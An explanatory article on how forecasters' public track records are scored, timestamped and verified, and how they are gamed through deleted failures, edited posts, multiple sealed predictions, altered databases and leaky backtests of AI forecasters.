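# Verified public track records for forecasters and how they are gamed

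## What a forecaster's track record is and how it is scored

A forecaster's track record is the list of their predictions and how each one turned out. Readers use it to decide how much weight to give the forecaster's next prediction. The US Weather Bureau was scoring probability forecasts by 1950, and public websites now score the predictions of thousands of amateurs. A list of successes alone proves little, because someone who made a hundred predictions and shows only the ten that came true has the same list as someone who made ten and got them all right.

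A track record supports trust only when it meets six conditions:

- Each prediction carries a date that outsiders can check, from before anyone knew the outcome.
- The record is complete, with the failures in it as well as the successes.
- It belongs to one identifiable person, who has no second record under another name.
- The predictions are clear enough that strangers would agree on whether each one came true.
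- The scoring is fair, so that honest probabilities earn the best score and nobody gains by answering easier questions.
- The record is long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the result.

Doing well on one condition does not make up for doing poorly on another. For example, precise timestamps on twenty good forecasts mean little if the forecaster published two hundred and deleted the rest.

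### Who controls the record

Many forecasters keep their own list of predictions in a blog post each January, a spreadsheet or a series of social media posts. They choose which predictions to include, word them and judge for themselves whether each one came true. Many of these lists are honest, but a reader usually has only the forecaster's word for it.

In a registry, someone other than the forecaster keeps the predictions, which the forecaster files before the outcome and cannot withdraw. The keeper therefore controls the dates and contents of the record, while the forecaster still chooses what to file and how to phrase it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs something close to a registry for public figures who never signed up for one. Its pages list predictions by politicians, scientists and business leaders, each with a source and a date. Readers submit the predictions and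 moderators approve them, so the public figures don't control the selection, but it depends on what readers happen to notice.

On a tournament platform, where many people answer the same questions for a ranking or a prize, the organiser also controls the questions. Metaculus moderators review and edit every public question before it opens, and only the site's administrators can decide the answer. A forecaster who withdraws a forecast stops earning a score but keeps the score, good or bad, for the time the forecast stood. Forecasters still choose which questions to answer and when.

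In a prediction market, traders use real or play money to buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the current price serves as a rough probability. The operator controls the ledger of trades and the rules for settling them. Traders choose which bets to make and how much to stake. A trader's record consists of gains and losses rather than stated probabilities, so the scores described below do not apply to it directly.

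### From a question to a score

A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and a stated way of deciding the answer. One of Metaculus' examples is whether Brent crude oil will top $140 a barrel before May 2022. The forecaster answers with a probability, say 20%, and can usually revise it until the question closes.

Resolving a question means deciding its answer once the facts are known. The resolution criteria are written rules specifying which facts make the answer yes, no or a given number. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract between the platform and its forecasters. Administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

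A single probability is hard to call right or wrong. If an event with a 20% forecast happens, the forecast may still have been sensible, since one in five such events should happen. A scoring rule therefore gives each forecast a number based on the outcome, and the forecaster's score is the average over many questions. The most common rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and more negative for worse forecasts.

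Suppose a forecaster says 90%, 70% and 20% for three events, and only the first happens.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| 70% | did not happen | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| 20% | did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| Mean | | 0.18 | −0.51 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.25 | −0.69 |

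On both measures, the forecaster does slightly better than someone who always says 50%. The 70% forecast accounts for nearly all of the forecaster's penalty.

Published Brier scores come on two scales. The original, set out for weather forecasts in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, this counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so the score runs from 0 to 2. On this scale, the three forecasts above score 0.36, and always saying 50% scores 0.50. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of the 2010s, which a team called the Good Judgment Project won, used the original scale, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A score of 0.30 is better than always saying 50% on the original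 scale, but worse on the 0-to-1 scale, where always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The two main public platforms also use different scores, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Metaculus rescales the log score so that 50% earns 0 and certainty about the right answer earns 100. On that scale the three forecasts earn +85, −74 and +68, a mean of +26. For questions whose answer is a number or a date, forecasters give a probability distribution over the possible values. One standard score for these forecasts adds up the Brier scores for "will the answer be below this value?" over every value.

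### Why an honest probability scores best

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. He complained that a bad grading system changes what forecasters say. A forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will get a good grade than to predict the weather, and end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do either.

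The obvious scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, with higher scores better, fails this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question asking whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecaster says 17% and has an expected score of 0.72, while one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.80. Exaggerating raises the expected score, which is highest for a forecast of 0%.

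A proper scoring rule is one that a forecaster optimises, in expectation, by stating the probability actually believed. A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score qualifies. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one the forecaster states. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

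q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and any misstatement worsens that score by the square of its size. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying either 90% to look bold or 50% to look cautious.

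Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that under the same formula, being off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so a short record can hardly separate a very good forecaster from a fairly good one.

The log score is also proper, but it differs sharply from the Brier score at the extremes. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then occurs gets minus infinity, which is why Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1.

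Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose nine of ten events happen, and one forecaster said 99.9% every time while another said 65%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.10 to 0.15, but the second has the better log score, −0.49 to −0.69, because the log rule heavily penalizes the single miss at 99.9%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data if the forecasters are imperfect. Choosing a rule is partly a judgment about how bad a confident mistake is, and a platform should choose before the forecasts come in.

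A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities if they want the best expected score, but those who want to win a prize, or who can choose their questions, may have other incentives.

### Calibration, and telling likely events from unlikely ones

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely will happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so they were overconfident. Rain still became more frequent as their stated probabilities rose.

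Good calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will be perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

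Proper scores combine calibration and discrimination, but the two can be separated again. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate, and for the Brier score it depends only on the questions. Here is the formula applied to three imaginary forecasters over ten days, three of which are rainy.

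| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on five days, including all three wet ones; 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Cora | 90% on Ben's five days; 0% on the rest | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.165 |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can tell the risky days from the rest. Cora picks out the same five risky days as Ben but overstates the danger, since rain fell on only 60% of the days she called 90%. Her Brier score is still clearly better than Ada's. Hoessly lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as a common misreading, and Cora's result shows why it is wrong. The reverse mistake, assuming that a well-calibrated forecaster must be good at telling risky days from safe ones, matters just as much for track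 records. A chart showing that a forecaster's 70% predictions came true 70% of the time looks impressive, but Ada could produce an equally accurate chart without being able to tell one day from another.

### Comparing one forecaster with another

An average Brier score means little unless you know which questions it covers. If only one event in ten happens, a person who says 10% every time scores 0.09 with no skill. On questions as uncertain as a coin toss, the best possible forecaster averages 0.25. In simulations where the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, Hoessly found that a forecaster who knew every one of them would still typically score 0.167.

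The usual remedy is a relative score, which measures a forecaster against others on the same questions. Metaculus's version, the peer score, takes the forecaster's log score, subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the question, and multiplies by 100. If three people say 90%, 70% and 50% about an event that happens, their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower the average score. The weakness is that a forecaster's score depends on who else forecasts the question. The person who said 70% would have had a clearly positive score against weaker forecasters.

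A tougher standard is the crowd forecast, which combines the forecasts of everyone who answered. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Individual errors tend to cancel out unless the whole group leans the same way, so the crowd does better than most of its members. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its crowd. The crowd's peer score is also normally positive, so a forecaster with a positive peer score may still do worse than the crowd forecast that anyone can see on the question page. That forecast is hidden at first on many tournament questions because forecasters could otherwise earn a decent score by copying it.

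Scores can also depend on coverage, which is the share of available questions, or of a question's open time, for which a forecaster had a forecast in place. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero. In its example, a question stays open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the last. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, an average of +27. Someone who forecast 80% only on the last day would get +68 for that day but about +14 overall.

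### Keeping score of political experts

Political forecasting went without this sort of record-keeping for much longer than meteorology did. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that pundits had two standard excuses for a failed prediction: the event had almost happened, or it was going to happen later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s to get past such excuses. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts.

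Collins's *Expert Political judgment* reports that Tetlock asked each expert to spread ten points over three possible outcomes, for example economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. He then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. The experts did better than undergraduates but barely better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. Neither years of experience nor working inside their own specialty made much difference. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock named overconfidence as the main finding. Things that experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many small ones. He thought television preferred the first group, which suggests that prominence is a poor substitute for a score.

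Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts' forecasts in the book did contain information, although many readers took it to show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts did struggle to beat forecasters from other fields, and simple extrapolation from base rates was hard to beat on matters such as leadership turnover. The original results mostly concerned the next one to five years, so they did not settle whether longer-range forecasting is hopeless.

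The study also produced no public track record for any individual expert, because Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. It recorded in detail how experts do as a group, but readers can't use it to decide which of them to trust. The experts' memories would not have been a reliable substitute. Collins notes that after the outcomes were known, many of them claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

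## Proving when a prediction was made

A written prediction is better evidence than a forecaster's memory only if readers can tell when it was written. A timestamp is evidence that a particular text existed by a particular time, which for a prediction must be before anyone could know the outcome.

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a given date. Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford, contrasts this with a kidnapper's photograph of a hostage with that day's newspaper, where the newspaper proves that the photograph was taken no earlier than that day.

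A timestamp doesn't prove that the text was the person's only prediction, or even that the person wrote it, since anyone can timestamp someone else's words. Peter Todd, who developed a timestamping service, gives the example of a dispute over what a colleague said in a chat a year ago. A timestamped copy of the chat doesn't prove what the colleague said, because someone who expected the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions.

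### The Cummings blog post

On 25 May 2020 Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, told a press conference that he had written the year before about "the possible threat of coronaviruses". A post on his blog dated 4 March 2019 did mention a coronavirus. But a blog's owner can change a post and leave the old date on it.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages, including many of Dominic Cummings's 2019 blog post. Online Journalism Blog's *How Wayback Machine and a sitemap file was used to factcheck* (2020) explains how to use them. The earliest copy, from 31 March 2019, confirmed that the post existed then. A copy from October 2019 did not contain the word "coronavirus", but one from May 2020 did. Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited* compared copies saved closer together and placed the change between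 8 and 15 April 2020, several months into the pandemic.

Archive copies can only show that an edit happened between two saves. For a closer date, the fact-checkers used the blog's sitemap, a list of pages that the site's software generates for search engines. It showed that the post was last modified on 14 April 2020 at 20:55:20. A sitemap doesn't record what changed, and it comes from the author's own site, so it would have been weak evidence without the archive copies. Manavis (2020) reported in *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses* that Downing Street confirmed the edit the day after the press conference.

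The new paragraph quoted an article about laboratory accidents, including one in China that infected researchers with SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. An unnamed government source said the original post had already linked to that article, so Cummings could fairly say that he had worried about pandemics in 2019. But the blog's only mention of a coronavirus was added thirteen months after the date on the post.

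News articles, like personal blog posts, can be edited silently. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a New York Times article whose text changed after publication with no notice to readers and no change to its date.

### Who could fake the date

The kinds of timestamp differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust.

| Source of the date | Who could falsify it | Other weaknesses |
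|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's own blog | The forecaster | An edit leaves no public trace unless someone saved a copy |
| A social media post | The company that runs the site | The forecaster can delete the post, and screenshots are easy to forge |
| A web archive copy | The archive's operator, and sometimes the owner of the original page | There may be no copy |
| A forecasting platform's log | The platform's staff | Outsiders usually can't check the database |
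| A public blockchain | No single person or company | The time is only accurate to within a few hours |

Web archives are especially useful for checking people who never agreed to keep a record, but an archive's operator can alter the saved pages. In January 2026 the operator of archive.today, which has no connection to the Internet Archive, began using visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. In February, Wikipedia editors found that he had also altered some saved pages, replacing one of his aliases with the blog owner's name. English Wikipedia had almost 700,000 links to the site, and its editors agreed to remove them, according to Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. The known alterations were part of a personal feud, but readers have no easy way to check whether other pages were changed.

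The owner of an archived page can sometimes change the copy too. A saved page can contain code that fetches its content from the owner's server whenever someone opens the copy, so the owner can change what the "old" page displays. TU Braunschweig's *Memories at risk* (2025) reports that this worked in seven of the eight archives that researchers tested with their own websites. The researchers could also detect an archive's visit and show it a false page or none at all. A cautious reader would therefore prefer a copy of a plain page, or copies that several unconnected people saved.

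Often no archived copy of a prediction exists. Major news outlets, including the New York Times and USA Today, have begun to block the Wayback Machine so that AI companies can't train on saved articles (Lozo 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*). This will make pundits' predictions in newspaper columns harder to check.

A forecasting platform's log records every forecast automatically, so no one has to remember to save it, but readers must trust the staff, who could in principle change the database. Other users provide some protection, since many of them see a public forecast when it is posted.

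A blockchain timestamp removes the need for that trust. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one, so the string works as a fingerprint. The free service behind OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* uses Bitcoin, whose ledger of transactions is public and stored on thousands of independent computers. The service works in three steps:

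1. It takes the fingerprint of the user's file and hashes it together with other people's fingerprints, then hashes the results together, until a single fingerprint depends on all the files.
2. It writes that last fingerprint into a Bitcoin transaction. The transaction becomes part of a block, which carries a time.
3. It gives the user a small proof file that lists the calculations leading from the original file to the block.

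Anyone can repeat the calculations, and if the result matches the value in the block, the file existed when the block was created. According to Todd, a block's time is accurate to within two to three hours. That is accurate enough for a forecast about next year's economy, but not for one made on election night while the votes are coming in.

The same method can protect archives. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd timestamped 750 million of the Internet Archive's files so that even the Archive could not change one unnoticed. But timestamping would not reveal the Braunschweig trick, because the stored file stays the same and only the content it fetches changes.

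### Sealed predictions

Forecasters sometimes want credit for a prediction without publishing it yet. They may worry about influencing the outcome or giving away a valuable idea. Galileo handled this by publishing his observation of Saturn's strange shape as a scrambled string of letters and unscrambling it later. The modern equivalent is a hash commitment. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is there a convenient way to make "sealed" predictions?*, gives the procedure:

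1. Write out the prediction in full.
2. Add a long string of random characters, perhaps a hundred of them.
3. Run the whole text through a hash function such as SHA-512 and publish the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date.
4. After the outcome, publish the prediction and the random characters. Anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published fingerprint.

The random characters stop people from guessing the text. A fingerprint can't be reversed to recover the text, but if the text were only the word "cats", anyone could hash every four-letter combination until one matched. Without the random characters, a prediction that names one of five election candidates would be just as easy to uncover.

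The method also depends on using a hash function for which nobody can construct different texts with the same fingerprint. Researchers had already learned to do this for MD5, an old hash function, when Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* in November 2007. They gave an MD5 fingerprint of their prediction, then admitted that they had prepared twelve documents with that fingerprint, each naming a different winner.

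Kelsey and Kohno's *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (2006) had already shown that a cheat doesn't need to know the possible answers in advance. The cheat builds a large set of text fragments that all lead to one fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Once the outcome is known, the cheat writes it down and searches for filler that joins it to one of the fragments. Kelsey and Kohno estimated that this takes about 2⁸⁷ steps for a 128-bit function such as MD5, without using its special weaknesses, and about 2¹⁷² for SHA-256. The second figure is far out of reach, so a forecaster who uses a modern function can't cheat this way.

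A much simpler trick works with any hash function. The forecaster publishes one fingerprint for "yes" and another for "no", then reveals whichever turns out to be right. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who publishes a fingerprint of each set is certain to have a perfect one with a genuine timestamp. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described a paper version, in which you post yourself ten sealed letters with different predictions and burn the nine that fail.

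The defence is to make the number of sealed predictions public. A forecaster can publish the topic in plain words next to each fingerprint, so that two fingerprints on one topic look suspicious. *Predic-tweet* proposes adding a third party who guarantees that every sealed prediction is eventually revealed. In *Sealed Predictions*, a pseudonymous developer called George describes a working website along these lines. Each entry has a public summary and opens automatically on a set date, and users can't delete anything. George concedes that he could read sealed entries early, so users have to trust him. The site also can't detect whether a user has sealed the opposite prediction elsewhere.

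If a forecaster has published fingerprints of ten predictions and revealed only three, readers can reasonably count the other seven as failures.

### Why a backtest is not a record

A backtest tests a forecasting method on events that have already happened. Investors have long tested trading strategies on old prices, and researchers now test AI forecasting systems in a similar way. Most of these systems use large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text. Testing them on future events can take months or years, so researchers often give a system only the information available at some past date and ask it about events since then.

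A backtest produces its forecasts after the outcomes have occurred, so a timestamp cannot show that they were made beforehand. Readers have to trust that the system had no access to information from after the simulated forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways such information can leak in.

When an AI system is tested on past questions, the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question to an AI system in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could only know the answer in 2025 if it was "no". A system that knows the date of the test can work this out without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by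 Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. Dai and colleagues' dataset included a question on whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs could correctly answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions by using such patterns.

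Search engines are the second route. Many AI forecasters look up news, and researchers restrict the search to pages from before the test date. But websites update old pages without changing their dates, and sidebars and comments show current material. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

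The third way to date a prediction is by the model's training cutoff, the date after which its knowledge is supposed to stop. Developers publish this date, but they mean it as guidance for users. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data ran past October, because October newspapers had discussed a November meeting and the model could have guessed the day.

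Researchers can reduce the leaks by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, using only events from after the model's public release, and limiting searches to sources with reliable dates. Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any published result, and a leak that helps all systems equally may not change how they rank. But readers cannot tell from a backtest's score alone whether it reflects skill or leaks.

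Live testing, in which the system answers before the event, prevents all three kinds of leak because there is no answer yet to leak. Organisers now run live tournaments for forecasting bots. A system can still do well in a live test by copying the crowd forecast from a public website, so Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much better than the crowd it does.

### How early the forecast came

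A forecast with an accurate timestamp can still be worth little if it was made the day before the outcome. Suppose a question stays open for 90 days and resolves yes. Dan says 50% for 89 days and moves to 97% on the last day, when newspapers are reporting that the event is about to happen. Eve says 80% throughout. Which of them gets the better Brier score depends on which forecasts count.

| | Dan | Eve |
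|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Forecast 30 days before the end | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average over all 90 days | 0.247 | 0.04 |

If the record keeps only final forecasts, Dan looks like the better forecaster, although he offered nothing useful for 89 days. Metaculus avoids this by averaging scores over the whole time a question is open. Comparing everyone's forecasts on the same earlier day also works.

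Dan did nothing wrong by changing his mind, because good forecasters revise their probabilities when news arrives. A sound record keeps each version with its own date instead of overwriting the earlier ones. Cummings's added paragraph would have been fine under the heading "Update, April 2020".

The official resolution date can also be misleading, because people often know the outcome well before then. The outcome of an election is usually clear weeks before officials certify it. A forecast made during those weeks still predates the resolution, so readers should compare its date with the day the outcome became clear.

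Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting AI forecasters' results separately for each time horizon (the time between forecast and outcome), and the same breakdown would help with human forecasters. Someone who does very well on questions a week ahead may simply follow the news closely, which helps little with a question about the next decade.

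## Records that leave out the failures

Selective reporting means showing the predictions that succeeded and hiding, deleting or ignoring the rest. Timestamps don't prevent it. Even if every prediction shown is genuine, correctly dated and the forecaster's own work, the record can still mislead, because readers assume it is complete.

People can leave out a forecaster's failures without meaning to deceive. A columnist may remember predicting the last recession but forget predicting two others that never happened. Journalists who profile a forecaster tend to write about the famous success. Readers then see the successes but not how many predictions the forecaster made.

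### How many hits luck provides

Suppose someone with no special knowledge makes 20 independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the guesser has about an 88% chance of having at least one success to show.

| Number of guesses | Chance of at least one hit if each guess has a 10% chance | Chance of at least one hit if each guess has a 1% chance |
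|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

How strongly a hit suggests expertise depends on how many predictions the forecaster made. Suppose an expert gets half of their long-shot predictions right and a guesser gets a tenth right. If each makes one prediction, the expert is five times as likely to be right, so a hit is decent evidence of expertise. If each makes 20 and shows only the hits, the expert will almost certainly have at least one, but the guesser will too 88% of the time, so a hit barely helps to tell them apart. If both have to show all 20, only one hit among them is strong evidence of guessing, because the expert would normally have about ten.

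Hiding some failures can be more convincing than hiding all of them, because a record that includes some failures looks more honest. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and 70 of them happen, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.21. Deleting 20 of the 30 failures leaves 80 predictions, 70 of which came true, and improves the score to 0.14.

### The 2014 World Cup account

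Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the 2014 football World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. Around the end of the match, people noticed a Twitter account called @FifNdhs with five tweets, all posted before kick-off. One called for proof that FIFA, football's world governing body, was corrupt. The other four said that Germany would win 1–0, that Germany would win in extra time, that Götze would score, and that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time. Tens of thousands of fans took the tweets as evidence of a fixed match, according to International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal*.

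*A 'FIFA corruption' Twitter handle that is totally corrupt* (The News Minute, 2014) reports that whoever ran an account accusing FIFA of corruption had tweeted many versions of a match and deleted the wrong ones. The usual method is to post every plausible outcome on a locked account, which strangers can't read, then delete the wrong guesses and unlock it, according to Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014). In this case, someone had taken a screenshot before the deletions. Without it, outsiders would have seen only the five remaining tweets, all with genuine dates.

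StatsChat's *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, points out that none of the four predictions was improbable by itself. Splitting the forecast into four tweets also greatly reduced the number of tweets the author needed. Covering ten scorelines, four ways of winning (either team, in normal or extra time), forty possible scorers and four periods of play would take 10 + 4 + 40 + 4 = 58 separate tweets. Covering every combination in its own tweet would take up to 10 × 4 × 40 × 4 = 6,400. Readers who see the four surviving tweets together are impressed by the combination, although the author never had to guess it.

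The same trick works wherever the forecaster controls what the public sees. For example, a gambler can bet on both sides and post a photograph of only the winning slip.

### What a registry must do

Followers of @FifNdhs would have recognized the trick at once if someone else had kept all of its tweets, as a registry does. But an independent registry that requires people to file predictions before the outcome and bans withdrawals must also publish how many predictions they filed, including the failures and the ones that nobody could judge. Otherwise the public may see only the successes, even if the registry's archive is complete.

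A registry can score only the predictions filed with it. A forecaster might file "yes" with one registry and "no" with another, or file only the predictions that feel safe and make the rest on television. Forecasters can partly address this by declaring in advance what they will file, such as every inflation forecast they publish this year, so that readers can notice if any are missing. Likewise, a commentator on AI who grades a list of predictions each December should have published the whole list in January.

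### The Premonitions Bureau

One early registry collected dreams and visions. In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan. The psychiatrist John Barker appealed for reports from anyone who had sensed the disaster coming, and Peter Fairley, science editor of the London *Evening Standard*, publicised the appeal. Barker received 76 replies. According to Moran's (2022) review of Sam Knight's book about the episode, Barker pressed the writers for details and witnesses, then concluded that precognition might be as common as left-handedness.

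All of these reports reached Barker after the disaster. Someone who has had many bad dreams will remember the one that resembles the news, and Barker had no way to count the others. He and Fairley therefore asked the newspaper's editor to let readers send in premonitions before the events. The Premonitions Bureau opened in January 1967 and received 469 reports in its first year, according to an essay by the psychologist Leo Ruickbie, quoted in *The Premonitions Bureau* (rtraer, 2022). The Bureau catalogued and scored hundreds of reports over 18 months, according to *A data bank for the nation's dreams and visions* in The Psychologist.

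The Bureau's design was sound on custody and dates, because the newspaper held the reports and received them before the events they were supposed to foretell. Judging the reports was harder. A dream about a plane crash seldom comes with a deadline or resolution criteria, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether a crash is close enough. Ruickbie calls several of the reports "deadly accurate", but luck alone would produce about nine matches if each of the 469 had only a 2% chance of resembling something in a year's news.

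The judges also had a stake in the result. Barker already believed in precognition. The psychologist Susan Blackmore writes in *Horses for Courses* that Fairley had come across the names of winning racehorses through coincidences. Even so, she reports, the London bureau and a similar one in New York found no impressive evidence that people could predict winners.

According to the magazine Kinfolk, Barker and Fairley published the premonitions that appeared to come true. A newspaper reader who saw only those was in much the same position as the followers of @FifNdhs, although the Bureau's files held a fuller list. The successes can be judged only against the total of 469 premonitions.

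### A registry whose contents changed

A registry protects a record only as long as its keeper preserves the entries. The clearest evidence of how this can fail comes from stock analysts, who work for brokerage firms and publish recommendations such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". The I/B/E/S database, formerly owned by the data company Thomson Financial, holds these recommendations from October 1993 onwards. Researchers use it to study whether analysts can pick stocks, and investors use it to design trading strategies.

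In *Rewriting History* (2009), Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven copies of the database obtained between 2000 and 2007, all going back to 1993. They matched entries by brokerage firm, company and date, and in each comparison looked only at the years that both copies covered. A recommendation from 1996 should be the same in a 2002 copy as in a 2003 copy, so any difference meant that the historical record had changed.

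| Copies compared | Entries in the earlier copy | Changes, as a share of those entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 17.4% |
| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 21.7% |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 1.6% |

Across all the comparisons, 131,413 entries disappeared and 74,214 new ones appeared with old dates. Another 15,828 showed a different recommendation, such as "hold" instead of "buy". Nearly 24,000 lost the analyst's name, which removes the recommendation from that analyst's track record but not from the database.

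These changes followed patterns, whereas random errors would have blurred the data without favouring anyone. In every copy, the changes disproportionately affected bold recommendations, meaning those at least one step away from the average of other analysts. Readers would most want to check these predictions, because an analyst who agrees with everyone else reveals little about their own skill.

Ljungqvist and colleagues then tested how the changes affected analysts' apparent records. Every six months they sorted analysts into five groups by how well their recent upgrades and downgrades had done, then measured how far the top group beat the bottom group over the next six months. The top group did better in every copy, so the finding that some analysts are consistently better held up. But the gap was 15% wider in the 2001 copy than in the corrected 2007 data, 20.5% wider in the 2002 copy and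 7.5% wider in the 2004 copy, so someone using those copies to choose analysts would have trusted past records too much. The differences for the other three copies were not statistically significant.

The errors made the records less reliable in general, but not all of them made analysts look better. In the 2004 copy, stocks rose by an average of 2.30% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data.

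Thomson blamed most of the disappearances on a clerical error. Brokerage firms word their advice differently, so the database used a table to convert each firm's phrases to a five-point scale. When a firm changed its wording, a clerk sometimes typed the new phrase over the old one, and the system could no longer convert any of the firm's earlier recommendations. In September 2001 this removed all 1,716 "market perform" recommendations from one firm. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, but did not find the cause until the researchers enquired in 2007. Many analysts' names were lost in a separate clean-up in 2003.

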